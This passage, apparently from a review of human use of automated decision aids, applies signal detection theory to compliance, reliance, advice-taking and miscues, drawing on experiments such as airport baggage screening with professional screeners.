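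One group had no aid, and another had a perfect one. A third had an aid that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth had an aid that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials, and the researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
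| Agreed with correct alarms | | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Agreed with false alarms | | | 0.35 | |
| Agreed with correct silences | | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Agreed with silences that were misses | | | | 0.05 |
| d' | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did significantly worse in both accuracy and speed than students with the miss-prone aid. Misses did not affect compliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded an alarm, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm.

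The evidence that false alarms also lowered reliance comes from the joystick task. In the seconds before anything happened, average tracking error was 243 in the false-alarm group and 182 in the miss group, compared with 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The paper's text contradicts its numbers on which of these last two groups did better. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were apparently watching the gauge while the aid was silent, even though it never missed a failure.

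However, the students agreed with 92% of correct silences, almost the same as the 93% in the perfect-aid group, although each student had only eight silent trials. The aid also sounded an alarm on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and nearly half of these alarms were false. Students who read the gauge early may therefore have been preparing for an alarm that would almost certainly need checking, rather than distrusting the aid's silence. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but note that such preparation should have made responses faster, and they were slower.

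Dixon and colleagues' conclusion that the false-alarm group complied too little is also doubtful. An unaided student with a d' of 3.03 and a neutral cutoff would mistake a safe gauge for a failure less than 7% of the time. After a false alarm, students in this group did so 35% of the time. The alarms' positive predictive value was 0.56, which justifies almost no shift from the best unaided cutoff. After an alarm, the students' hit rate of 0.93 and false-alarm rate of 0.35 give a d' of only about 1.9, so they had become worse at reading the gauge. An interruption in the middle of a difficult calculation might have caused this, but a misplaced cutoff could not have.

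An ideal user would have done at least as well with either imperfect aid as with none. Each aid's verdict was little better than chance on 72 trials and certain to be correct on the other eight. False alarms did more harm than misses in this experiment, but partly by lowering sensitivity, which compliance and reliance do not measure.

Perfect predictive values are unusual, and Wiczorek and colleagues did not use them. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits. Half of the grids contained a 3. In the aided blocks, a red or green cue preceded each image. For two groups, the cue's positive predictive value was 0.90 and its negative predictive value was either 0.75 or 0.95. For the other two, the negative predictive value was 0.90 and the positive predictive value was either 0.75 or 0.95.

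Changing the negative predictive value made no significant difference to how far students shifted their cutoff after an alarm (a red cue), but changing the positive predictive value did affect the shift after silence (a green cue). When 95% of red cues were right, students raised their cutoff after a green cue. When only 75% were right, they ignored green cues, even though 90% of these were still correct. For a student with the students' average unaided d' of about 1.2, the ideal shift after a green cue that is right 90% of the time is 1.8. In every group, students would have had a higher d' if they had just copied the cues.

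This result comes from the answers, so it is better evidence than tracking error that false alarms lower reliance. But each group had only 15 people, and the researchers did not directly compare the effect they found with the one they failed to find. The cue with the lower predictive value also had a lower d' (1.93 versus 3.03), so students who dismissed the green cues may have been reacting to a worse aid overall.

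Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms hurt reliance because people notice them more easily: somebody who checks an alarm discovers the error at once, while a miss can go unnoticed. That explanation fits less well with Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, where every trial had a visible cue and feedback. They suggest that people fear misses more than false alarms, so any doubt about the aid first makes them less willing to trust it when it gives no alarm. They also cite Gérard and Manzey, who found that a few misses cut reliance sharply but that compliance fell only after a larger drop in the positive predictive value. Reliance may therefore simply be easier to reduce than compliance.

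Other results suggest that people's responses to alarms and to silences are independent. In a laboratory experiment with 25 people in each of five conditions, Schuler found that participants who could learn from feedback adjusted the two responses separately, each to the appropriate predictive value.

Bartlett found no evidence that an aid's false alarms hurt performance more than its misses. Participants in a simulated baggage screening task worked with or without an aid that was right 95% of the time. The experiment independently varied the aid's bias and the participants' own, to test whether people work better with an aid that shares their bias. The result suggests that the earlier finding depends on the conditions, though it doesn't prove that the two kinds of error are equally harmful. An aid that errs on one image in twenty gives people much less reason to resent its alarms than one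 that sounds a false alarm on 32 trials out of 80.

Designers therefore have some reason to worry about frequent false alarms when the user has a second task, but little reason to assume that every false alarm does more harm than a miss, especially when the aid is accurate.

### Crying wolf

After many false alarms, people may respond slowly or stop responding, even when an alarm is true. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*. An ideal user would also act on fewer alarms if most of them were false, so the effect is not necessarily a failure.

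At a prevalence of 1%, the original aid's positive predictive value is 0.07, so an ideal user who considers the two errors equally bad will dismiss most of its alarms. Each alarm still multiplies the odds of a target by 8, from 1 to 99 to 8 to 99, and should lower the user's cutoff by 1.15. The user still says "no target" so often because the low prevalence has already made the unaided cutoff very strict. Crying wolf does harm when the user shifts the cutoff less after an alarm than the aid's hit and false alarm rates justify, which can't be determined from compliance alone.

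Compliance based on final answers also doesn't distinguish a person who inspects the image after every alarm and rejects most alarms for good reasons from one who has stopped looking. Both have low compliance, but only the first will find a bomb. Their hit rates after an alarm will differ, and so will their eye movements or the time they spend on the image. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, people responded slowly to true alarms but agreed with 93% of them, which looks more like checking the alarms than ignoring them.

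People can also keep responding to warnings they should ignore. In Meyer's experiment, students sorted visual signals in a simulated production task with help from a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but they responded to worthless warnings until the end, even though these should not have shifted their decision threshold at all. Such warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the signal being judged. A box drawn around part of an X-ray image may be hard to ignore for the same reason, since nobody can inspect that part without seeing the box.

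### Expectations and what users know about the aid

People's reactions to an aid's errors depend on what they expected. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) tested nearly 275 students in three experiments on finding a camouflaged soldier. In one experiment, as Du and colleagues describe it, participants looked at 200 pictures of terrain with help from either an automated or a human aid. Half the participants then learned how many errors the aid had made. Finally, participants chose whether to rely on the aid for ten trials drawn at random from those they had completed.

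Across the experiments, participants tended to rely on themselves. They said they thought better of automated aids than of human ones, yet they were more likely to disuse the automated aids. Dzindolet and colleagues explain this contradiction with a "perfect automation" schema. People who expect a machine to be nearly perfect are surprised by its errors and lose trust in it, whereas they expect a human helper to make some mistakes. Participants rated both kinds of aid better when they knew the number of errors.

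Disuse is easy to define when people choose between the aid's answers and their own, because they ought to choose whichever was more accurate. But this is a narrower test than the ideal-user calculation, because someone could rightly choose the aid's answers and still lose accuracy by never overruling the aid on an obvious case.

Knocton and colleagues asked 70 participants to look for mines that the researchers had inserted into sonar images of the sea floor. A simulated recognition system drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. In one block of 100 images, half of them with a mine, the system gave 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines. In another, it gave 12 false alarms and missed 5. Its d' was about 2 and its accuracy was 83% in both blocks. Before each block, the researchers told half the participants what the false alarm rate would be and that the system might detect more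 or fewer mines as a result.

Informed participants trusted the system more, but neither group's trust differed between the two settings. When the system became more liberal, the uninformed group's average cutoff moved from 1.12 to 1.01. The informed group's moved only from 1.12 to 1.09, which was not significant. An ideal user whose own d' was 2 would shift the team's overall cutoff by only about 0.05, because giving less weight to alarms and more to non-alarms would offset most of the change in the system. The uninformed participants therefore seem to have shifted slightly too far in the same direction as the system, though the differences are small.

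Telling participants about the aid's bias toward misses or false alarms did not improve their sensitivity. They were right on 84% of images in their second unaided block, 81% with the stricter system and 82% with the more liberal one. d' was significantly lower with the more liberal system than in that unaided block. These values are hard to interpret because a hit counted only if the participant clicked close to the mine. The ordinary formula for d' does not strictly apply when a hit requires locating the target, and clicks in the wrong place make participants' cutoff look stricter than it was.

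Du and colleagues' experiment shows that the form of the information matters most for reliance. Their drone aid had a slightly liberal cutoff and a d' of either 1.5 or 3, and 30% of trials contained a threat. Participants counted as complying or relying only if they did not look at the photographs.

| Participants knew | Reliance, weaker aid | Reliance, better aid | Compliance, weaker aid | Compliance, better aid |
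|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 18% | 48% |
| Overall success rate | 47% | 80% | 32% | 58% |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 33% | 55% |

When the weaker aid stayed silent, it was right 92% of the time, but people who knew only its hit and correct rejection rates accepted fewer than 40% of its silences without checking. Those who knew the predictive values accepted more than 80% and could spend more time on the joystick task. Differences in compliance with alarms were not significant. Du and colleagues report that many participants found the joystick task dull and checked the photographs partly for that reason.

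Du and colleagues treat reliance as optimal when its rate equals the negative predictive value, which means people should accept 92% of the weaker aid's silences and check the other 8%. But someone who checks a random 8% of silences will find only about 8% of the missed threats. If all silent trials look alike until the person opens the photographs, checking is worth the time on all of them or none. Higher reliance was probably better in this task, but the match between people's reliance rate and 92% does not show that they had found the best strategy.

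Earlier results on likelihood information are mixed. Du and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested an aid for telling friendly soldiers from enemies. The aid was always right when it identified a friend, but its answer "unknown" could mean a friend, an enemy or a neutral person. People relied on the aid more appropriately when they were told how reliable "unknown" was. In a 2011 follow-up, people also discriminated better when the display showed that reliability alongside the aid's identification. In a 2017 sonar task, by contrast, rings showing how likely a target was did not help people distinguish targets from noise. Schuler found that people with likelihood information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who had to learn from feedback.

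### Noticing that an aid has got worse

The predictive values that a user learned last year may no longer hold if a scanner has worn or smugglers have changed their methods. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how far an aid's reliability must decline before people notice without a warning.

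One reanalysis used data from an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Each person completed 12 scenarios. In a training phase of at least 60 trials, they learned the aid's accuracy, which was either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 trials, its accuracy stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, and the person pressed a button when they first decided that it had fallen. The aid's errors were false alarms in some scenarios and misses in others.

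Tan and colleagues define the detection threshold as the decline at which a person has a 50% chance of having pressed the button within a given number of trials. After 40 trials, the threshold was about 10 points for both aids. After 100 trials, it was 2.5 points for the aid that began at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that began at 90%. The thresholds after 20 trials, 18 and 16 points, are extrapolations, since no aid declined by more than 10 points. Tan and colleagues conclude that a good record makes people slower to report a small decline, and they recommend interfaces and training that lower the threshold.

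Like a hit rate, this kind of threshold depends on both sensitivity and the cutoff. For a typical participant, their fitted model gives the following chances of a report within 100 trials.

| Aid's initial accuracy | No decline | 5-point decline | 10-point decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

A person who reports a decline that never happened has made a false alarm. These false alarms were common with the 75% aid and explain much of its lower threshold. Treating the 10-point decline as the target gives a d' of about 1.8 for the 75% aid and 2.9 for the 90% aid. People were therefore better at recognising a decline in the more accurate aid, as one might expect, since a fall from 90% to 80% doubles its errors while a fall from 75% to 65% raises them by 40%. An interface that only made people more willing to report a decline would lower the threshold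 but also produce more false alarms.

The task also made declines in the aid's accuracy easier to notice than usual, because participants checked its outputs one by one and knew that its accuracy might fall. A screener who does not check the cases an aid leaves unflagged never learns about most of its misses, so the aid's miss rate could rise much further before anybody notices. Tan and colleagues' model does not separate false alarms from misses, so it cannot measure how much harder the misses were to detect, even under these favourable conditions.

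## Scoring whether a person can tell right advice from wrong

The table of four outcomes can also be applied with the aid being right as the signal to detect. Agreeing with a right verdict is then a hit, and agreeing with a wrong one is a false alarm. d' measures how well the person tells right advice from wrong, and c measures how reluctant they are to accept advice, whether right or wrong.

In the thousand-image example, the aid is right on 890 images (80 true alarms and 810 correct silences) and wrong on 110. The results for the person who found 76 targets and raised 36 false alarms with the aid's help are as follows.

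| | Person agrees | Person disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid right** | 862 | 28 |
| **Aid wrong** | 32 | 78 |

The person agrees with 97% of the classifier's right verdicts and 29% of its wrong ones. This gives a d' of 2.41, so the person appears to be excellent at telling right advice from wrong.

### Agreement that would have happened anyway

Like the agreement rates for alarms and silences, this score includes much agreement that would have occurred without the aid. If the person and the aid err independently, the person's unaided answers will match 785 of the aid's right verdicts (0.88) and 15 of its wrong ones (0.14), which gives a d' of 2.28. The aid raised the person's accuracy from 88% to 94% but this score by only 0.13.

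Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, had 160 people decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with verdicts from a simulated facial recognition system. The researchers based the verdicts on a real algorithm and added errors so that the system was right on 38 of the 40 pairs. They told participants that it was right 95% of the time.

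Participants' accuracy rose from 82.2% without the classifier's verdicts to 91.3% with them. The reported averages imply that participants who saw the verdicts agreed with 93% of the right ones and 44% of the wrong ones. Answers given without seeing the verdicts would have matched 82% of the right ones and 22% of the wrong ones by coincidence. The d' for raw agreement therefore fell slightly, from 1.70 to 1.63, even though accuracy rose.

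Participants would have done better by copying the aid, which made two errors in 40. On average, they overruled 2.6 of its correct verdicts and corrected 1.1 of the two wrong ones, so they finished with about 3.5 errors. Carragher and colleagues report the same shortfall from five earlier experiments. Participants seem to have expected this shortfall. Although they knew the aid's accuracy, on average they predicted they would score 81.5% with its help, and 79% of them predicted a score below the aid's.

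The 130 participants who said beforehand that they trusted the aid gained more from it than the 30 who did not. They also accepted 47% of its errors, compared with about 33% for the others. Greater trust may therefore have made people accept more advice without making them better at judging it.

### Counting only the disagreements

For a fairer score, the evaluator records the person's answer before showing the advice. If the aid then gives the same answer, the person has nothing to accept or reject, so the evaluator scores only the cases where the person and the aid disagree.

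In the example, the person's unaided answers conflict with 105 right verdicts and 95 wrong ones. Suppose the images look the same to the person the second time. An alarm lowers their cutoff and silence raises it, so they will never abandon an answer that the aid confirms. Their final answers then imply these changes of mind:

| Aid's verdict | Disagreements | Person accepts the verdict |
|---|---|---|
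| True alarm | 24 | 12 |
| Correct silence | 81 | 65 |
| False alarm | 81 | 11 |
| Missed target | 14 | 6 |

The person accepts 77 of the 105 right verdicts (0.73) and 17 of the 95 wrong ones (0.18). This gives a d' of 1.54, well below 2.41, and a c of 0.15. The ideal user who considers misses and false alarms equally bad would accept 0.83 of the right verdicts and 0.18 of the wrong ones, for a d' of 1.87.

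Part of this d' comes from favouring the aid's silences over its alarms rather than from judging individual verdicts. When the person and the aid disagree, most of the aid's silences are right and most of its alarms are wrong. Someone who accepted every silence and rejected every alarm without a second look at the image would accept 0.77 of the right verdicts and 0.15 of the wrong ones, giving a d' of 1.79. The person's d' is 1.10 within alarms alone and 1.03 within silences alone. An evaluator who wants to know whether people can spot a particular bad verdict should therefore score alarms and silences separately, as with compliance and reliance.

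People who give a first answer before seeing advice might defend that answer and accept less advice, or they might examine the case more carefully and judge the advice better. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the second possibility with 48 physicians and final-year medical students, who classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of them answered before seeing the aid's advice and could then revise their answer, while the other half saw the advice first. The aid was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

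Giving a first answer did not improve performance overall. In the last block, where the aid was always wrong, people who had answered first ended with 52% correct and the others with 65%. If people had been defending their first answers, one would expect them to do better than the others. But this block also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, and each group had only 24 people. An evaluator's safest course is to include a group that gives no first answer and check whether its final accuracy is similar.

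### Taking advice or taking a vote

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the disagreement score to ask why people gain so little from good advice. For a task with two possible answers, they write the team's accuracy as

accuracy = P × A + P × (1 − A) × (1 − W) + (1 − P) × A × R

P is the person's accuracy alone, and A is the aid's. When the two disagree, the person accepts a share R of the right advice and a share W of the wrong advice. The first term covers cases where both are right, the second covers cases where the person rejects wrong advice, and the third covers cases where the person switches from a wrong answer to a right one. The formula assumes that the person and the aid make errors independently, and that people never change an answer the aid confirms. For the example, the formula gives 94.1%, and the actual figure was 94.0%.

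Berger and colleagues compare this with a vote. A person and the aid answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The second person's accuracy then replaces both R and 1 − W in the formula, because nobody has to judge advice. If both people in the thousand-image example have the same ability and everyone errs independently, the vote will find 83 targets, raise 25 false alarms and classify 95.7% of the images correctly. That is slightly better than the ideal user of the aid, but it takes a second person's time on 200 images.

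To test the vote, the researchers reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements from 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying lesions in colonoscopy videos, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The researchers simulated the vote, rather than running one, by combining answers that people had given without the aid. The vote was more accurate than advice-taking in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although in four of them the interval for the difference included zero. When the researchers pooled the data, the vote was more accurate by about 4.5 points.

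People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The table below shows how often the final decision matched the AI's in those cases, along with d' and c calculated from the average rates.

| Who settles the disagreement | Sides with a right AI | Sides with a wrong AI | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person who receives the advice | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| A second person, without advice | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.48 | −0.31 |

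Berger and colleagues blame both poor discrimination and too little use of advice, but emphasize the first. The averages suggest that too little use explains most of the gap between advice and the vote, since the two rows have almost the same d' but very different cutoffs. In 1,000 cases, the AI was right in about 210 disagreements and wrong in about 130. Advice-takers got about 175 of these 340 right, and the vote got 210. With the same d' of 0.43 and the best cutoff, advice-takers would have got about 215. At their actual cutoff, they would have needed a d' of about 1.05 to match the vote.

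Poor discrimination still limits the gain from relying on the AI more. Siding with the AI at every disagreement would have got 210 cases right, and the best cutoff would have got only about five more.

These averages also hide large differences, because the AI's accuracy ranged from 52% to 87%. When people looked for fake hotel reviews, they were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so simply accepting more advice would have closed the gap. With book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and their cutoff was already close to neutral. There only a large improvement in discrimination would have helped. (For four datasets, the researchers had to infer acceptance by comparing separate groups with and without advice, which makes those rates less certain.)

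Explanations did not clearly fix either problem. Four of the datasets included 16 conditions in which people saw explanations or similar help. The vote was more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two and worse in three. All three of the worse results came from the hotel reviews, where a second person was little better than chance. The vote's main disadvantage is that it needs the second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

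### What the aid's confidence can add

A person may judge advice poorly because nothing in it distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) study how much the aid's own confidence can help. They use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random right verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell them apart, and an AUC of 1 means that every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one. An aid can be systematically overconfident and still have a high AUC, because AUC depends only on how the verdicts rank by confidence.

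In their model, an ideal person follows the aid whenever its confidence makes it more likely to be right than they are. If the person is equally sure of every answer, the team's accuracy is

accuracy = P × [A × Φ(r) + (1 − A) × Φ(r + D)] + A × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = [ln(P/(1 − P)) − ln(A/(1 − A))]/D − D/2

P and A are again the two accuracies. D is the difference between the aid's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, measured in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The AUC equals Φ(D/√2). The first part of the formula covers verdicts whose confidence is too low for the person to follow, so the person's own answer stands. The second part covers right verdicts that the person follows.

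Li and Steyvers tested the idea with 110 people, who watched moving dots in four colours and named the most common colour. Each person answered, saw the verdict and confidence of one of five aids, and could then revise their answer. The last column gives the formula's result for each group's accuracy before advice.

| Aid's accuracy | Aid's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal by the formula |
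|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The least accurate aid helped people more than three of the four more accurate aids did, because people could tell from its confidence when to ignore it. People also came close to the ideal performance given by the formula, although the formula underestimates what is possible when a person is surer of some answers than others.

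This seems to conflict with Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments, where showing the strength of the aid's evidence made no measurable difference. But their aid erred on only 7% of images, so there were few errors for people to catch. Li and Steyvers' aids erred on at least a third of trials, and an AUC of 0.99 means that confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones almost perfectly. Real aids may not offer the same choice between accuracy and informative confidence. Across 102 versions of language models on a reading comprehension test, the two correlated at 0.84, so the more accurate model usually had the more informative confidence too.

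### What counts as appropriate use

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who oversee an AI system. They treat the system's error as the signal, so catching a wrong output is a hit and objecting to a right one is a false alarm. With these labels, the person in the example has a hit rate of 78/95, or 0.82, and a false alarm rate of 28/105, or 0.27. The person's d' is still 1.54, but c changes sign, from 0.15 to −0.15. Berger and colleagues build on this account but reverse the labels, so the people they call conservative about taking advice are liberal about reporting errors.

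In this account, good oversight means detecting errors reliably and then intervening effectively. A d' for detection measures only the detecting. A person might recognise a wrong verdict but lack the time or authority to overrule it, and a score based on final answers would count that as a failure to detect the error.

Langer and colleagues extend the account to unfair outputs, where the evaluator must first choose a standard of fairness. An output can be unfair by one standard and fair by another, so an objection to it can count as a hit or a false alarm depending on the standard chosen.

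The *appropriateness of reliance*, a measure proposed in 2023, consists of two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is the rate at which the person switches to the aid's answer when their first answer was wrong and the aid's was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the rate at which they keep their first answer when it was right and the aid's was wrong. With two possible answers, these rates equal R and 1 − W, so the person in the example scores 0.73 and 0.82.

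Either share can mislead when read alone. The experiment that introduced the measure asked 199 people to identify fake hotel reviews with an aid that was right on exactly half of them. Without explanations, people kept 72% of their right answers against wrong advice, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But they also kept 70% of their wrong answers against right advice, so they tended to keep their answers either way and could barely tell right advice from wrong (d' = 0.04). When the aid highlighted the words that led to its classification, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, self-reliance barely changed, and d' rose to about 0.23.

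In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an image classification experiment with 126 people, explanations shown alongside confidence scores increased correct self-reliance and reduced correct reliance on the AI. A stricter cutoff for accepting advice would produce this pattern even if people had become no better at telling right advice from wrong.

To pass on the 2023 measure, the team must do better than both the person alone and the aid alone. Schlicker and colleagues suggest testing separately whether the team does better than the aid and whether it does at least as well as the unaided person. With the failing aid in the last three blocks, their participants did better than the aid but worse than unaided, so they passed the first test and failed the second.

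The thousand images show how much discrimination each standard requires.

| Use of the aid | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 88.0% |
| Accepts half of it at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 88.5% |
| Copies it | 1 | 1 | 89.0% |
| Person in the example | 0.73 | 0.18 | 94.0% |
| Ideal user | 0.83 | 0.18 | 95.0% |

If the aid is more accurate than the person, the team can beat the unaided person even when the person can't tell right advice from wrong. But if someone accepts right and wrong advice equally often, the team's accuracy is a weighted average of the aid's accuracy and their own, so it never exceeds the higher of the two. To beat the aid, the person has to be right more often than wrong when they overrule it.

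When an aid is very accurate, a person's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well they can tell its right advice from its wrong advice. In the face-matching experiment, 37 people scored exactly 95% with the aid. Eight of them had copied every verdict, while another eight had corrected both of the aid's errors and overruled two right verdicts. These two groups would score very differently if the aid started getting most cases wrong. In the last block of heart sounds, the aid was wrong about every recording, so anyone who copied it would have scored 0%, but the participants still got 58% right.

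## Simulated screening with realistic images and professional searchers

In the dot experiments, the evidence filled the whole image, so nobody could overlook it. A person looking at a bag or a mammogram has to search it, and can miss a target either by never looking at it or by looking at it and mistaking it for something harmless. Many aids for search tasks put a frame around the suspicious area, which affects both where the person looks and how suspicious they are.

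Suppose a screener looks at the target in 80% of the bags that contain one and recognises 90% of the targets they look at, so their hit rate is 0.72. A frame that always drew their eyes to the target would raise it to 0.90, even if they didn't treat the alarm as evidence. A frame around a harmless object could instead make them stop searching too soon. If they then looked at only 60% of targets, their hit rate would be 0.54. If the targets were harder to recognise, and the screener recognised only 40% of those they looked at, a frame that always drew their eyes to the target would raise the hit rate from 0.32 to 0.40. Any further gain would require treating the alarm as evidence.

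A *miscue* is an alarm that marks the wrong place in an image that does contain a target. The table of four outcomes does not show miscues. If an aid designed to detect knives frames a hairdryer in a bag that contains a knife, its alarm counts as a hit. If the aid is designed to detect only explosives, the same alarm counts as a false alarm, even though someone should open the bag because of the knife.

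*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) summarises the earlier evidence on miscues. Students who searched greyscale X-ray images for knives missed most of them when the aid marked the wrong place. Radiologists looking for breast cancer benefited from computer marks on the cancer, but less from marks elsewhere (Alberdi and colleagues, 2004; Kunar and colleagues, 2017). In an eye-tracking experiment, people mainly inspected the marked areas.

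People may also find it harder to use an aid well in a search. The students in Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley's study fell further below the ideal with simulated baggage than people had with dots. This may be because searchers who find nothing don't know what they failed to look at, so they overrule correct alarms too confidently. Professional screeners have the advantage of knowing what a bomb looks like on an X-ray.

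### True alarms that screeners ignore

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports an experiment in which 122 airport screeners searched simulated cabin baggage for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and wires, which trained screeners recognise well. A bare explosive has none of these and often looks like a harmless lump of organic material. An automated aid put red frames around areas that might contain explosives.

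The researchers compared three aids. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Zurich research centre that also provides training software for screeners, gives the aids' hit and false alarm rates. The percent correct in the table assumes that 9% of images contained explosives, roughly what the predictive values imply.

| Aid | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | Positive predictive value | Percent correct | Compliance |
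|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like machines then in use | 0.86 | 0.20 | 1.92 | 0.3 | 81% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.5 | 92% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.3 | 88% | 32% |

The third aid represents an airport using the first machine on only a quarter of bags. This divides both true and false alarms by four, so the predictive value of an alarm stays the same. But d' falls by more than half, because the absence of an alarm now usually means only that the machine was off. This aid has a higher percent correct than the first one, although it finds only a quarter as many explosives. Hügli and colleagues conclude that d' and predictive value together describe an aid better than accuracy alone.

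How much an aid helped depended on its d' and on the difficulty of the target. Screeners found 79% to 88% of complete bombs with every aid, even the one that marked only 21% of explosives, so they needed little help with these. Bare explosives were much harder to find, and the two aids with the higher d' helped a great deal with them. Compliance varied with an aid's predictive value instead. It was nearly the same with the first and third aids, despite their very different d'.

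Compliance was also close to the predictive value itself, at 28%, 48% and 32%. This match is weak evidence of how well screeners chose which alarms to accept, because compliance would equal the predictive value whether they accepted alarms at random at that rate or judged every alarm correctly. They accepted true alarms more often than false ones, which suggests that they were not choosing at random.

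With the first aid, the screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. Out of 100 bare explosives, the aid would mark about 86, and the screeners would accept about 43 of those alarms. Even if they found all 14 that the aid missed, the team would find only 57, far fewer than the 86 marked by the aid alone.

Hügli and colleagues call this a strong cry-wolf effect. Frequent false alarms probably contributed, but some screeners may have looked inside the frame, seen a harmless-looking lump and cleared the bag. A team with a hit rate of 0.57 and a false alarm rate of 0.04 would have the same d' as the first aid, so the low hit rate alone does not prove that the team discriminated worse than the aid. The screeners cleared most of the aid's false alarms, and the team's false alarm rate was about the same with all three aids.

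The relative harm of the two errors is a stronger reason to call rejecting these alarms disuse. When someone can't judge the framed object at all and 30% of alarms are right, they should accept the alarm if a miss is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing an explosive is far worse than searching two or three bags unnecessarily.

### Bombs hidden in electronics

Difficulty also affects whether screeners find the targets that an aid misses. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, hid bombs, guns and knives inside laptops and other electrical items, such as kettles. They analysed the results of 98 professional screeners in three groups. One group saw the electronics in separate trays without an aid. Another saw them in trays with an aid that had a hit rate of 0.75 and a false alarm rate of 0.09. The third had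 the same aid, but the electronics were inside packed bags, where many airports would like passengers to leave them because it speeds up the queue.

The aid helped screeners detect bombs in trays. When the electronics stayed in the bags, screeners ignored many alarms and missed many bombs. They also missed most of the bombs the aid had not marked, which Huegli and colleagues attribute to overreliance on the aid.

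That explanation needs stronger evidence. Each screener saw 384 images, 16 of them with a bomb, and the aid missed only four of these. The result therefore depends on very few bombs, which may have been unusually hard to see. No group searched packed bags without an aid, so the experiment can't show how many of the four a screener would have found unaided. Missing them also isn't necessarily misuse of the aid, because about 335 of the 339 images it didn't flag had no bomb, so even an ideal user would require strong evidence before overruling it.

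The 2025 experiment suggests that screeners can compensate for an aid's misses when they can recognise the target. Its bombs were not confined to electronics, and the aid marked 75% of them. The three groups found between 90% and 93% of all the bombs, so even if they found every marked bomb, they must have found at least 60% to 72% of the unmarked ones. This is a problem for designers because an aid can help most with targets that people cannot recognise, but people are also least able to check its alarms or notice its misses on those targets.

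### False alarms on bags with another weapon

In the 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues examined whether wrong alarms for explosives make screeners miss guns and knives. They tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each screener had 15 seconds to judge each of 534 colour images and had to click on any item they considered a threat. Of these images, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. Every group's aid gave 48 correct alarms and 32 wrong ones, but the groups differed in which images had the wrong alarms.

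| Group | Wrong alarms on the 64 gun and knife images | Wrong alarms on the 406 images with no target | Team's hit rate for bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 0 | 32 | 0.93 |
| Miscues only | 32 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Both | 16 | 16 | 0.90 |

The small differences for bombs were not significant. Screeners in the group without miscues found significantly more knives than those in either of the other groups, by about eight percentage points. Guns are larger and more alike in shape, and miscues affected their detection less clearly. Screeners in the group with both kinds of error found fewer guns than those in the group without miscues, but the group with only miscues did not differ significantly from the group without them.

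The eight-point difference is an average over all knife images, including those without a miscue. In the group with only miscues, half the knife images had one. If the other knives were unaffected, detection must have fallen by about 16 points on the images with a miscue. In the group with both kinds of error, a quarter of the knife images had a miscue, so the same calculation gives a fall of about 32 points.

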